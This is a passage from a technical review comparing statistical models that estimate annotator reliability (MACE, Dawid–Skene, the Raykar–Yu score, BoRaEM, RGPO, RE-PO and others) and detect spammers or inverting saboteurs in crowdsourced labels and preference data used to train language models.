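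The paper also proves how many labels are enough. It measures the quality of a group by the average of (2p−1)², which is the average of s² in the notation used earlier. In the spammer–hammer model this equals the share of hammers, so it keeps the symbol q. If items go to annotators at random, and there are enough items in total and per annotator, then

(32/q) · ln(2/ε)

labels per item keep the expected share of wrong labels below ε. Majority vote can need a number proportional to 1/q², and does in the spammer–hammer model. Halving the share of hammers therefore doubles the number of labels in the algorithm's guarantee but roughly quadruples what majority vote needs. If everyone is equally accurate, there is nobody to mark down and this advantage disappears.

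The formula is more useful for showing how the required number of labels scales with q and the target error rate than for calculating that number. With q = 0.3 and a target error rate of 1%, it gives 565 labels per item, which is impractical. An analyst who knew exactly which annotators were hammers would need only 11, because they would make mistakes only on items that no hammer had labelled, and then only half the time. The algorithm's real requirement is probably much nearer to 11 than to 565.

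Karger and colleagues also tried the algorithm on Mechanical Turk, where 28 people answered 50 questions about which of two colours was closer to a third. They estimated q at about 0.175. Their theory predicted that the algorithm would overtake majority vote at about five labels per item, but it did so at about eight. In their simulations, running more rounds made the results worse below the crossover point.

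The algorithm can handle inverters even though the spammer–hammer model doesn't include them. Its updates are the ones you get by assuming that each annotator is either always right or always wrong, with equal probability. An inverter's y values can therefore turn negative, which reverses their votes. As with the methods in the previous section, this works only if the average accuracy is above 0.5.

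Fixed-answer spammers are a bigger problem, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not capture them. Suppose eight annotators label a large set of items, half of which are truly A. Five annotators are honest and each right 80% of the time, while the other three always answer A. On the agreement scale c from the previous section, each honest annotator's agreement with the other four honest annotators adds up to 4 × 0.36 = 1.44. Each spammer's agreement with the other two spammers adds up to 2. Repeated updates favour the group with the larger total, so the algorithm eventually labels every item A and is right half the time. A majority vote would be right on about 76% of items.

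### MACE: the true label or a personal habit

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, built a model specifically to find spammers on Mechanical Turk. MACE stands for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation. It lets the same person work honestly on one item and spam on the next, and generates the labels as follows:

1. Draw the item's true label, with all K options equally likely.
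2. For each annotator who labels the item, decide at random whether that person is spamming on it. The probability of spamming is 1 − θ.
3. If the annotator is not spamming, record the true label.
4. If the annotator is spamming, draw a label from ξ, that person's own distribution over the K options, whatever the truth.

This θ is a single number per annotator, unlike the matrix entries θ_j(k, l) in the previous section. Random and fixed-answer spammers both have a θ of 0, but a random spammer's ξ is spread evenly across the options, while a fixed-answer spammer's ξ is all on one option. *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (Ba, Mancenido and colleagues, 2024) states that MACE considers only fixed-answer spammers, but that seems to be a mistake, since Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on both kinds.

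In MACE, an annotator who tries always gets the answer right. Hovy and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, but it keeps the number of parameters low. With four options, MACE needs four parameters per annotator, compared with twelve for Dawid–Skene. However, MACE cannot represent someone who confuses two particular categories, and it treats honest mistakes as spamming. An annotator with a θ of 0.7 may have ignored 30% of the items, or may have worked hard on all of them but made some mistakes.

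EM fits MACE much as it fits Dawid–Skene, except that the E-step also computes the probability that each label was genuine. Suppose an annotator has θ = 0.6 and answers A 90% of the time when spamming. Any wrong label must be spam. A correct A is genuine with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.63, and a correct B with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.94, because the annotator seldom answers B when spamming. The M-step sets θ to the average of these probabilities over the annotator's labels, and estimates ξ from the expected number of times the annotator gave each label when spamming. Hovy and colleagues ran 50 rounds of EM from each of 100 random starts and kept the fit with the highest likelihood.

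They also fitted a version by variational Bayes, a method that approximates the whole distribution of each parameter. This version's prior on θ favours values near 0 and 1, on the assumption that people either try or don't care. The table gives the correlation between each measure of an annotator's reliability and that annotator's accuracy against expert labels.

| Measure | Textual entailment (164 annotators) | Order of events (76) | Word meaning (34) |
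|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with others | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Cohen's κ (agreement corrected for how common each label is) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| G-index (agreement corrected for the number of labels) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| MACE's θ, fitted by EM | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| MACE's θ, fitted by variational Bayes | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The variational version did best on all three tasks. Plain EM did worse than raw agreement on the word-meaning task, where nearly all annotators were right nearly all the time, so the prior matters as well as the model. These results are good evidence that modelling annotators works better than counting agreements. The comparison left out Dawid–Skene, so it doesn't show whether MACE ranks annotators better than that model does. All three tasks also have answers that experts can check, unlike many preferences between chatbot answers.

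Hovy and colleagues simulated groups of 20 annotators, in which up to ten were good annotators, each right 95% of the time, and the rest were spammers. MACE recovered the labels with fewer good annotators than majority vote needed, and it handled spammers who answered at random more easily than those who always gave the same answer. When most of the group were spammers, the variational version did worse than plain EM because its priors did not fit such a group. None of the simulated annotators deliberately gave wrong answers, although the paper describes these conditions as adversarial.

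### What happens to an inverter's votes

Under MACE, the probability of a correct answer on items of true category k is θ + (1−θ)ξ_k. Averaged equally over the K categories, this is

θ + (1−θ)/K

Since θ can't be negative, the average can't fall below 1/K, which is chance. The model therefore can't accurately describe an inverter who is right on 10% of two-choice items. The closest fit is a θ of 0 with an even ξ, which also describes someone who guesses at random, so MACE gives the inverter's votes no weight and can't distinguish the inverter from a guesser.

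An easy check, though, is to compute the share of each low-θ annotator's labels that match the labels the model inferred. It should be close to 50% for a guesser and close to 10% for this inverter.

The Dawid–Skene model can estimate the accuracy of 0.1 directly and give the inverter's votes a weight of −2.20. Suppose three honest annotators are each right 70% of the time and the inverter joins them, with the two options equally common:

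| Treatment of the inverter's vote | Share of items labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Count it like any other vote, splitting ties at random | 60% |
| Ignore it, as MACE does | 78% |
| Reverse it, as Dawid–Skene does | 91% |

Reversing an inverter's labels helps most when the inverter knows the answers well, as here, and when the honest annotators are weak. It usually helps less when questions have more than two options. For example, if an annotator picks at random among the three wrong answers to a four-choice question, each label rules out only one option.

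Reversing an annotator's votes is risky because their low accuracy may be due to chance. Someone who guesses on ten two-choice items has a 17% chance of getting three or fewer right, and an honest annotator with an accuracy of 0.6 has about a 5% chance. An estimated accuracy of 0.3 gives a weight of −0.85, so the model would reverse the honest annotator's votes. Reversal is also risky if behaviour changes. If an annotator misread the scale and then corrected the mistake, the model would continue to reverse their answers, which are now good. A saboteur who suspects that the votes are being reversed can do damage by answering honestly. On matters of taste, reversal treats a dissenter's preference as evidence for the opposite view, which is hard to defend.

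A reasonable compromise is to reverse an annotator's votes only when they have labelled many items, the whole interval for their accuracy lies below 0.5, and the pattern is stable over time. Otherwise, ignoring the votes loses some information but avoids the worst mistakes.

A strong group of inverters can still mislead MACE, even though its model ignores them. In the earlier example of three mediocre honest annotators and two skilled inverters, the inverters agree with each other far more than the honest annotators do. MACE would fit this best by treating the inverters as trustworthy and the honest annotators as spammers. Its ban on accuracies below chance rules out negative weights but does not determine which group is honest.

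### A score for uninformative annotators

A confusion matrix is hard to rank, so Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, reduce it to a single score. They define a spammer as someone whose chance of giving each label is the same whatever the truth. All the rows of such a person's matrix are identical. For a two-choice question, let α be the probability of answering "yes" when the truth is "yes", and β the probability of answering "no" when the truth is "no". The score is

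S = (α + β − 1)²

It is 0 for a spammer and 1 for a perfect annotator. In the worked example of a mistaken majority in the opening section, the two annotators who answered "1" both score 0.12 and the third, who was probably right, scores 0.49. With K categories, the score adds up the squared differences between every pair of rows:

S = (1/(K(K−1))) · Σ_{k<m} Σ_l (θ_j(k, l) − θ_j(m, l))²

Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't depend on how common each category is. If 95% of items are truly "no", someone who always answers "no" has an accuracy of 0.95 and a score of 0. Someone who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of item has a lower accuracy, 0.80, but a higher score, 0.36.

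With two options, MACE's θ equals α + β − 1 whenever that value is not negative. So with two options, MACE is the Dawid–Skene model with the options assumed to be equally common and below-chance annotators ruled out. It uses fewer parameters than Dawid–Skene only when there are three or more options.

Because the score squares α + β − 1, an inverter with an accuracy of 0.1 scores 0.64, the same as an honest annotator with an accuracy of 0.9. Raykar and Yu intended this, because they wanted to remove only people who add no information. The unsquared value is better for finding saboteurs, because it is −0.8 for the inverter and 0.8 for the honest annotator.

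A low score doesn't prove that an annotator was careless. When 33 volunteers labelled a set of Irish news articles, the people who ran the project reported that one low-ranked annotator had argued at length about what the question meant and had changed labelling strategy at least once.

Raykar and Yu also built the score into an algorithm called SpEM. It gives each annotator a prior that pulls α + β − 1 towards zero, and it estimates the strength of each prior from the data. The pull grows for annotators who look like spammers and weakens for good ones. SpEM removes annotators whose prior is stronger than a threshold, then re-estimates the labels from the rest.

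In a simulation with 5 good annotators, up to 100 spammers and 100 items, SpEM found almost 90% of the spammers. Ordinary EM found about 40% when Raykar and Yu flagged everyone whose estimated α + β − 1 was within 0.05 of zero. That cut-off is very narrow. If someone tosses a fair coin on 100 items, half of them truly "yes", the estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so it would fall within 0.05 of zero only 38% of the time even if the analyst knew every true label. A cut-off of 0.2 would catch about 95% of such guessers but might also flag the weakest good annotators. Much of SpEM's advantage may therefore come from the narrow cut-off used with ordinary EM, which suggests that analysts should set cut-offs according to the uncertainty in each person's estimate.

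### Three bad annotators in four models

The table shows how each model represents three bad annotators on a large set of two-choice items, half of which are truly A. The entries hold if enough honest people labelled the same items to determine the true labels. The inverter is right 10% of the time.

| Model | Random spammer | Fixed-answer spammer (always A) | Inverter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer–hammer | Accuracy 0.5, no weight | Accuracy 0.5, no weight, and the constant answer goes unnoticed | Classed as a spammer, no weight, although the message-passing algorithm can reverse the votes |
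| MACE | θ = 0, ξ split evenly, no weight | θ = 0, ξ entirely on A, no weight | θ = 0, ξ split evenly, no weight |
| Dawid–Skene | Both rows (0.5, 0.5), no weight | Both rows (1, 0), no weight | Rows (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), votes reversed |
| Raykar–Yu score | 0, SpEM removes the annotator | 0, SpEM removes the annotator | 0.64, SpEM keeps the annotator and reverses the votes |

Only the full confusion matrix distinguishes between an annotator who always gives the same label, one who guesses at random, and one who inverts the labels. MACE describes the guesser and the inverter in the same way, while the Raykar–Yu score is the same for the guesser and the annotator who always gives the same label.

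The fixed-answer column applies only when the options are equally common. If 80% of items were truly A, someone who always answered A would have an accuracy of 0.8, and a model with one accuracy per annotator would give each of their votes a weight of 1.39. MACE and Dawid–Skene would still give those votes no weight if they inferred the true labels correctly. In preference data, randomising which response appears on which side keeps the two options equally common.

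### Comparisons on the same data

These models have inferred labels with similar accuracy on the standard test sets. The table gives the share of labels inferred correctly. The MACE figures come from Hovy and colleagues, and the rest come from Raykar and Yu.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene, by EM | SpEM | MACE | Annotators removed by SpEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.91 | – | 11 of 39 |
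| Textual entailment | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 12 of 164 |
| Order of events | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 3 of 76 |
| Tone of headlines | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 | – | 1 of 38 |

SpEM removed more than a quarter of the bird annotators and gained one percentage point over EM. EM had already given those annotators little weight, so removing them changed few labels. Finding spammers is more useful for deciding whom to pay or invite back than for improving labels that a model has already weighted.

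*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) tested six models on four datasets. Three of the models were Dawid–Skene, its hierarchical version and MACE. The others were a model in which all annotators share one confusion matrix, one with item difficulty but no differences between annotators, and one with both item difficulty and annotator differences. Three of the datasets were the textual-entailment, order-of-events and word-meaning tasks. The fourth came from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players label how phrases in a text refer to one another. It is a harder test because the labels are spread unevenly and some players had confessed to spamming.

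Models that describe annotators individually generally did better than models that don't, but those that estimate each person separately, as Dawid–Skene and MACE do, could overfit when they had few labels per person. In the game data, half of the 294 players gave 13 labels or fewer. With four categories, Dawid–Skene has twelve free parameters to estimate for each player. MACE has four, which is still a lot to estimate from 13 labels.

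The hierarchical Dawid–Skene model therefore seems the best default when sabotage is possible, because it works even when each annotator has given few labels and can still represent someone who inverts them. MACE is a good choice for finding lazy annotators when items have several answer options and each person has given few labels, as long as someone checks the annotators with a θ near zero for signs of inversion. The spammer–hammer model is mainly useful for planning, since it gives a rough estimate of how many more labels each item needs as the share of guessers rises.

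## Estimating reliability from pairwise preferences

A comparison is a two-choice item, so every model described so far can handle it. But unlike most items, comparisons can provide evidence about each other. If A beats B and B beats C, that is evidence that A would beat C, even if nobody has compared those two. A model can give each comparison its own latent truth, which leaves this evidence unused, or it can give each response a score that all the comparisons share. This choice determines which annotators the model can check against one another.

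### A truth for each comparison or a score for each response

The first method applies the Dawid–Skene model directly, with "A is better", "B is better" and perhaps "tie" as the possible true labels. The model can estimate an annotator's reliability only from comparisons that other people also labelled.

The second approach adds a reliability term for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each item has the same underlying score for everyone and that annotators differ only in how closely their choices follow those scores. The model can therefore learn even from comparisons that only one annotator labelled. For example, if one person prefers photo 1 to photo 2 and photo 2 to photo 3, and another prefers photo 3 to photo 1, their choices conflict although they never judged the same pair. This works best when the same items appear in many comparisons. A chatbot's response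 usually appears in only one, so a network has to predict its score from the text.

CrowdBT, which dates from 2013, was an early model of this second kind. As Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe it, annotator s prefers item i to item j with probability

β_s·σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − β_s)·σ(r_j − r_i)

The annotator follows the right order with probability β_s and the reversed order otherwise. An annotator with a β_s of 1 always follows the scores, one with 0.5 is a spammer who answers at random, and one with 0 always reverses the order.

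The Boltzmann-rational model puts the reliability term inside the logistic function instead. If r_w is the score of the item the annotator chose and r_l the score of the other, the probability of that choice is

σ(β_s(r_w − r_l))

A β_s of 1 gives the plain Bradley–Terry model, 0 describes a spammer who answers at random, and −1 describes an inverter, whose preferences are reversed. An earlier method, HBTL, uses the same formula.

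The two models make different predictions about easy comparisons. The table gives the probability that an annotator picks the higher-scoring item.

| Gap between the scores | Plain Bradley–Terry | CrowdBT, β = 0.8 | Boltzmann-rational, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

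The CrowdBT annotator is right at most 80% of the time, however obvious the answer. This fits someone who answers 40% of comparisons without looking and gets half of those wrong. The Boltzmann-rational annotator makes mistakes mainly on close calls, which fits someone who tries but can't see small differences. A single careless click on an obvious pair therefore lowers an annotator's estimated reliability more under the Boltzmann-rational model, because under that model a good annotator almost never makes that mistake.

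Neither model has a term for an annotator who always picks the left-hand response. If the sides are randomised, such an annotator gets the same reliability estimate as one who guesses. FactorBT, another method that Shejole and colleagues tested, can distinguish the two. It assumes that an annotator sometimes follows the scores and otherwise follows a personal habit, such as favouring one side of the screen. MACE makes a similar assumption for ordinary labels, and neither method can represent an inverter.

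### Shift, scale and sign

Different scores and reliabilities can fit the same choices equally well. Adding 5 to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged because only score differences matter. In the Boltzmann-rational model, doubling every score and halving every β_s also leaves them unchanged, because the formula depends only on the product of β_s and the score difference. Changing the sign of every score and every β_s reverses the ranking but fits equally well, like the reversed solution in the Dawid–Skene model.

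In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) prove that these are the only ambiguities if two conditions hold. The comparisons must link all the items into one network, and shared comparisons between items of unequal score must link all the annotators who aren't guessing. The second condition isn't always necessary, because annotators can contradict each other without sharing a pair, as in the three-photo example.

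Shejole and colleagues fix the shift by making the scores average zero. To fix the scale, they divide the scores by their root mean square after each round and multiply every β_s by the same amount. Hosseini and colleagues instead fix the scale using the annotators' trust values, squeezing each one into the range −1 to 1 and then dividing by the largest.

A cut-off such as "flag everyone with a β_s below 0.3" can't be interpreted without knowing how the scores were scaled. If the scores have a root-mean-square size of 1, two items picked at random typically differ by about 1.4, and an annotator with a β_s of 1 picks the better of two items that far apart 80% of the time. The update formula that Shejole and colleagues use doesn't limit β_s to 1, so a careful annotator can have a much higher value.

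Normalising can't determine the sign. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that two solutions remain after their rescaling, the true one and its reverse. Both teams rely on trusting every annotator at the start. Shejole and colleagues start each annotator at 0.8, which they call a neutral assumption, and Hosseini and colleagues start at 0.01. The first scores then follow most of the choices, and the value for an annotator who opposes those choices moves towards the negative. Hosseini and colleagues say that this depends on most annotators being reliable.

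An honest majority of annotators may not be enough to prevent a reversed ranking, because the first scores depend on how many comparisons each person labelled. If ten honest annotators label 50 comparisons each, and two skilled annotators label 400 each and invert their answers, the two supply most of the data and the model will probably learn the ranking in reverse. A few reference labels are better protection. If the model's scores order 75% of pairs correctly, the reversed scores would match more of 20 reference comparisons than the original scores only about 0.4% of the time.

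### How BoRaEM fits the model

Shejole and colleagues propose BoRaEM, an algorithm that fits the Boltzmann-rational model by EM. Because the model uses a logistic function, no formula gives the best scores and reliabilities in one step. The algorithm therefore adds an artificial hidden variable to each comparison, chosen so that the likelihood becomes a simple quadratic once that variable's value is known.

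In the E-step, the algorithm replaces each hidden variable with its expected value, κ. If d is the current gap between the chosen item and the other, and η = β_s·d, then

κ = tanh(η/2)/(2η)

This is 1/4 when η is zero and shrinks as the model becomes more certain about the comparison, in either direction. The M-step then alternates between reliabilities and scores. With the scores fixed, each annotator's reliability is

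β_s = ½·Σd / (Σκd² + 1/v)

where both sums run over that annotator's comparisons and v is the variance of a prior centred on zero. The numerator rises when the annotator chooses the higher-scoring item and falls otherwise, so frequent wrong choices push β_s below zero.

With the reliabilities fixed, the scores are the solution to a set of linear equations. Each item's credit is half the sum of the β_s values of the people who chose it, minus half the sum for those who rejected it. An inverter's choice therefore lowers the chosen item's credit, and a guesser's choice doesn't change it.

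Without the prior, an annotator who always picked the higher-scoring item would get an infinite β_s. But the prior is centred on zero, the value for a random spammer, so newcomers look like guessers until they have labelled enough comparisons. If every gap is 1 and v is 1, the default, someone who is right on two comparisons out of two gets a β_s of 0.67, and someone who is right on ten out of ten gets 1.63. Newcomers' low estimates do little harm to the ranking, since they only reduce the influence of annotators with little data, but it would be unfair to dismiss annotators because of them.

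The paper also proves that each M-step ends close to its best solution. The numerical guarantee assumes that all scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The largest gap between two scores is then 0.2, so even an annotator with a β_s of 1 would choose the better item at most 55% of the time. Real comparisons are usually easier, and BoRaEM's rescaling gives the scores a much wider spread. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

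### BoRaEM on real and injected annotators

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two real datasets. In FaceAge, 4,091 annotators made 250,249 comparisons between 9,150 photographs of faces, choosing the older person in each pair. In Passage, 624 annotators made 11,763 comparisons between 472 texts, choosing the one that was harder to read. The correct rankings come from the people's real ages and the texts' standard reading levels.

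The main measure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the method puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one.

| Method | FaceAge tau | Passage tau | Seconds to fit FaceAge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.5754 | 0.3407 | 0.9 |
| FactorBT | 0.5785 | 0.3676 | 169.4 |
| CrowdBT | 0.5787 | 0.3779 | 138.2 |
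| HBTL | 0.5793 | 0.3688 | 83.1 |
| BoRaEM | 0.5795 | 0.3698 | 6.6 |

On FaceAge, BoRaEM orders 79.21% of pairs correctly, barely more than the 79.01% for the model that ignores who made each choice. One likely reason is that the people who built the dataset had already removed annotators who failed test pairs with large age gaps. On the Passage data, where there is no record of such a filter, modelling annotators improves results more, and CrowdBT does best. BoRaEM and HBTL fit the same formula and produce almost the same rankings, so BoRaEM's main advantage over HBTL is speed.

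The benefit is much clearer when many annotators are bad. Shejole and colleagues added simulated annotators, up to 80% of the original number, or 44.4% of the total. Three tests each used one kind: annotators who chose at random, always picked the same side, or gave inverted or misleading answers. A fourth test mixed the three kinds equally. Each simulated annotator made about as many comparisons as an average real one. On FaceAge, BoRaEM and HBTL kept the best rankings as the share of simulated annotators rose, with CrowdBT and FactorBT somewhat behind. Plain Bradley–Terry got substantially worse.

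Inverters do much more damage than guessers to a model that counts everyone equally. If 44.4% of annotators invert their answers and are otherwise as skilled as the rest, their votes cancel most of the honest ones and leave a net signal of 11%. The ranking still points the right way on average, but it would need about 80 times as many comparisons to be as precise as before. If the same share guessed instead, 56% of the signal would remain, and about three times as many comparisons would be enough. A model that learns to reverse the inverters' votes recovers nearly all of the loss from inverters. The test stops just short of half, beyond which inverters would outnumber honest annotators and it would be unclear whether the ranking was reversed.

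The paper reports that BoRaEM performs identically on FaceAge whether every annotator starts at β or at −β. The two fits have the same likelihood, but one ranking should be the reverse of the other and have a tau of about −0.58. The paper doesn't explain what flipped the reversed ranking back, which raises a question about some of these results.

The same problem affects a simulation that draws each annotator's β_s uniformly between −1 and 1. Inverters have the stronger influence in about half of the draws, so an algorithm that starts by trusting every annotator should often return a reversed ranking. Yet BoRaEM, HBTL and CrowdBT all score well. If the evaluation used the true ranking to choose the sign, these scores overstate what a user without reference labels could achieve.

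When Shejole and colleagues simulated only honest annotators and guessers, with β_s between 0 and 1, plain Bradley–Terry did better than the reliability models on sparse data. Each extra parameter adds some noise to the estimates, so the reliability models are worth using only when there are enough bad annotators and enough comparisons to identify them.

### Confusion matrices for MultiPref's annotators

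Huang and colleagues fitted a three-label Dawid–Skene model to MultiPref's judgments of helpfulness. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), estimates a confusion matrix for each of the 227 annotators over the labels "A is better", "tie" and "B is better". It then averages the three diagonal entries to get one reliability score per annotator.

The mean score was 0.646, and most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. An annotator who ignores the responses has three identical rows, so their diagonal entries add up to 1 and their score is exactly 1/3, whichever answers they favor. A score of 0.5 is therefore well above chance, unlike 50% accuracy on a two-choice task, which is chance.

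Averaging the diagonal also hides differences that matter for flagging. An annotator who never answers "tie", but is right 90% of the time when one response is better, scores (0.9 + 0 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6, below the average. An inverter who recognises 90% of ties, but picks the right response only 5% of the time when one is better, scores (0.05 + 0.9 + 0.05)/3 = 0.33, the same as a guesser. All of these annotators have different full matrices, so the matrices are more useful than the averaged scores for finding saboteurs.

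Huang and colleagues attribute a tail of scores below 0.4 mainly to annotators with very few labels. They don't report whether MultiPref's expert annotators scored higher than its ordinary crowdworkers, which would have been a useful check.

The inferred labels differ from a simple vote mainly in the number of ties. An unweighted vote labels 12.27% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties, while RGPO labels 29.03%. Huang and colleagues interpret the extra ties as ambiguous comparisons in which a vote would have forced a winner. That is plausible, but a fitted Dawid–Skene model treats "tie" only as a third category, so if many comparisons split the annotators between A and B, the model can put them there even if hardly anyone answered "tie".

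RGPO drops the ties and trains on the rest, giving more weight to comparisons on which the annotators agree. It measures agreement by weighting each vote in proportion to the annotator's reliability score. This reduces a guesser's influence much less than log-odds weighting does. A guesser with a score of 1/3 still has about half the influence of an average annotator, while log-odds weighting would give them none.

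Huang and colleagues combined RGPO with three training methods, DPO and two relatives called IPO and SimPO, on two small open models and two datasets. They used two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, to measure how often another language model preferred the trained models' answers to a reference model's. Adding RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount, and slightly lowered the other four. With DPO on Llama-3-8B, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.55% to 38.30%. The largest gains came with SimPO, which had done very badly on one of the datasets without RGPO.

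It is less clear that estimating annotator reliability caused the improvement. Most of the gain disappeared without the reliability model and its inferred labels, but these also determine which comparisons RGPO drops. It drops 1,753 more than the unweighted vote does, or 17% of the dataset. Huang and colleagues tested a simpler filter that removed labels annotators had marked as unsure. It helped less, but it removed only 4% of the labels. A fairer test would drop the same number of comparisons as RGPO, choosing those with the closest unweighted votes.

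### What column position measures

Huang and colleagues treated each of the six columns of labels in HelpSteer2 as one person and got scores from 0.479 to 0.699. If each column were a random mix of the same annotators, the scores should be nearly equal, because each column has thousands of labels. The spread suggests that a label's column is related to how the label was made. The first three columns also contain higher and more uniform ratings, and the sixth contains the smallest differences between responses.

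These scores measure how well the labels in one column agree with the others. That can help when combining votes, and RGPO improved most of the models trained on HelpSteer2. But a column can score low for several reasons. Its annotators might be weaker, or it might be used mainly for items that needed an extra opinion because the first annotators disagreed.

One saboteur would barely change a column's score. If someone with an accuracy of 0.1 supplied 1% of the labels in a column where everyone else averaged 0.65, the score would fall by about 0.006. Developers could make saboteurs detectable without naming anyone by including a random code for each annotator when they release preference data.

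### Learning reliability while training the model

Both of the next methods estimate reliability during training instead of beforehand. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply the CrowdBT formula to a language model. The model in training supplies p, the probability that the chosen response is truly better, and η is the annotator's reliability. The probability that the recorded label is correct is then

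w = pη / (pη + (1−p)(1−η))

Training then moves p towards w, whereas ordinary training would move it towards 1. Suppose an annotator has a reliability of 0.9. If the model gives both options in a comparison equal probability, p is 0.5 and w is 0.9. If the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 0.1, w falls to 0.5, so the label moves p no higher than 0.5. At a probability of 0.01, w is 0.08 and the label has little effect. The annotator's new reliability is the average of w over their labels, and the program updates it gradually during training.

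Cao and colleagues prove that this recovers the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities match the true preferences. In practice, the model is still learning those preferences from the same annotators. An annotator who disagrees with the model loses influence, so errors that the model already shares with most annotators are hard to correct.

Comparisons also provide little information about an annotator's reliability when the model is unsure. If p is 0.5 for all of an annotator's comparisons, w always equals η and the estimated reliability stays at its starting value. This probably helps explain the results on MultiPref, where most of the 227 annotators had estimates close to 1, with a tail of lower values. When Cao and colleagues raised the starting value from 0.80 to 0.99, the main group of estimates moved closer to 1.

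Huang and colleagues' mean of 0.646 describes the same 227 people, but the two sets of numbers are on different scales. A disagreement that counts as an error under Dawid–Skene can be explained as a close call under a shared reward. The order of the annotators is therefore more informative than the values, and it would be worth checking whether both methods rank the same people lowest.

Adding RE-PO to DPO training on MultiPref raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. But the largest such gain for Mistral-7B, from 28.5% to 35.5%, came on a dataset without annotator identifiers, where Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as one person's. RE-PO can thus help by discounting individual suspicious labels, without distinguishing between annotators. The gain was smaller with other starting values for the reliability,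 which gave a win rate of about 31%.

Hosseini and colleagues use the Boltzmann-rational formula to train simulated robots. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, uses gradient descent to learn a reward network and a trust value for each annotator at the same time. Each update raises an annotator's trust value if their choice agrees with the network's current rewards and lowers it if not. If an annotator guesses at random, the updates cancel out and the trust value stays near zero. If an annotator consistently chooses the worse option, the trust value becomes negative, and the network then learns from the reverse of their choices.

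The experiments used four simulated annotators, three reliable and one who either inverted every answer or guessed. No two annotators labelled the same pair, so only the shared reward network connected them. In two tasks with a robot arm, the trust values separated early in training and had the right signs, and a robot trained with an inverter present did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Ordinary preference training, which gives every annotator equal trust, failed on one of the tasks and did much worse on the other. In a harder running task, the trust value for the inverter also became negative, but the values were still changing when training ended, and the robot did less well than one trained on the true reward.

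### Do these methods find the right people?

A better ranking or chatbot is only indirect evidence that a method has identified the bad annotators. The table shows what each experiment could have revealed about them.

| Experiment | Annotators | Did the researchers know who was bad? | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoRaEM on FaceAge | 4,091 real, plus up to about 3,270 simulated | Yes, for the simulated ones | Quality of the ranking |
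| RGPO on MultiPref | 227 real | No | Quality of the trained models |
| RE-PO on MultiPref | 227 real | No | Quality of the trained models |
| RE-PO with added noise | One or two simulated | Yes | Estimated against known reliability |
| TriTrust-PBRL | Four simulated | Yes | Robot performance and each annotator's trust value |

The last two rows come closest to testing flags. In the added-noise experiment, Cao and colleagues treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and corrupted copies of a dataset by known amounts. The estimates followed the true reliabilities closely, including when one annotator stayed the same while the other got steadily worse. Together with the robot results, this is decent evidence that a shared reward can separate very different annotators who each supply plenty of data. But both experiments had too few annotators to show how many honest people a cut-off would wrongly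 flag in a group of hundreds, where some have labelled very little.

Shejole and colleagues could have answered that question in the FaceAge experiment with little extra work. They knew which annotators were simulated, so they could have sorted everyone by β_s and counted how many of the lowest values belonged to simulated annotators. The count would need cautious interpretation, because some of the real annotators may be careless too.

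All of the simulated saboteurs also acted independently. Inverters agree with one another only because each reverses the same overall ranking, which is the pattern a negative β_s describes. None of these tests included a group that answered most comparisons honestly but colluded to promote one kind of response. Such a group's choices would mostly follow the shared scores, so any of these methods could give its members high reliability estimates.

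## How many labels an annotator needs

Estimating one annotator's accuracy precisely takes a few hundred labels, even if someone can check every answer. Without the true labels it takes more, and other informative annotators must have labelled some of the same items. If every item has only one label, no number of labels is enough without some other source of information.

### With an answer key

Suppose an annotator gives the true label with probability p, and someone checks n of their labels. The estimated accuracy then has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side. For an annotator whose accuracy is 0.7, this gives:

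| Labels checked | 95% interval for accuracy | Log-odds weights in that interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0 to 2.2 |
| 67 | 0.59 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.45 |
| 200 | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.56 to 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.72 to 0.99 |

Twenty labels are too few to tell whether an annotator is guessing or excellent. Halving the width of the interval around an estimate of the annotator's reliability takes four times as many labels. The median annotator made only 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment.

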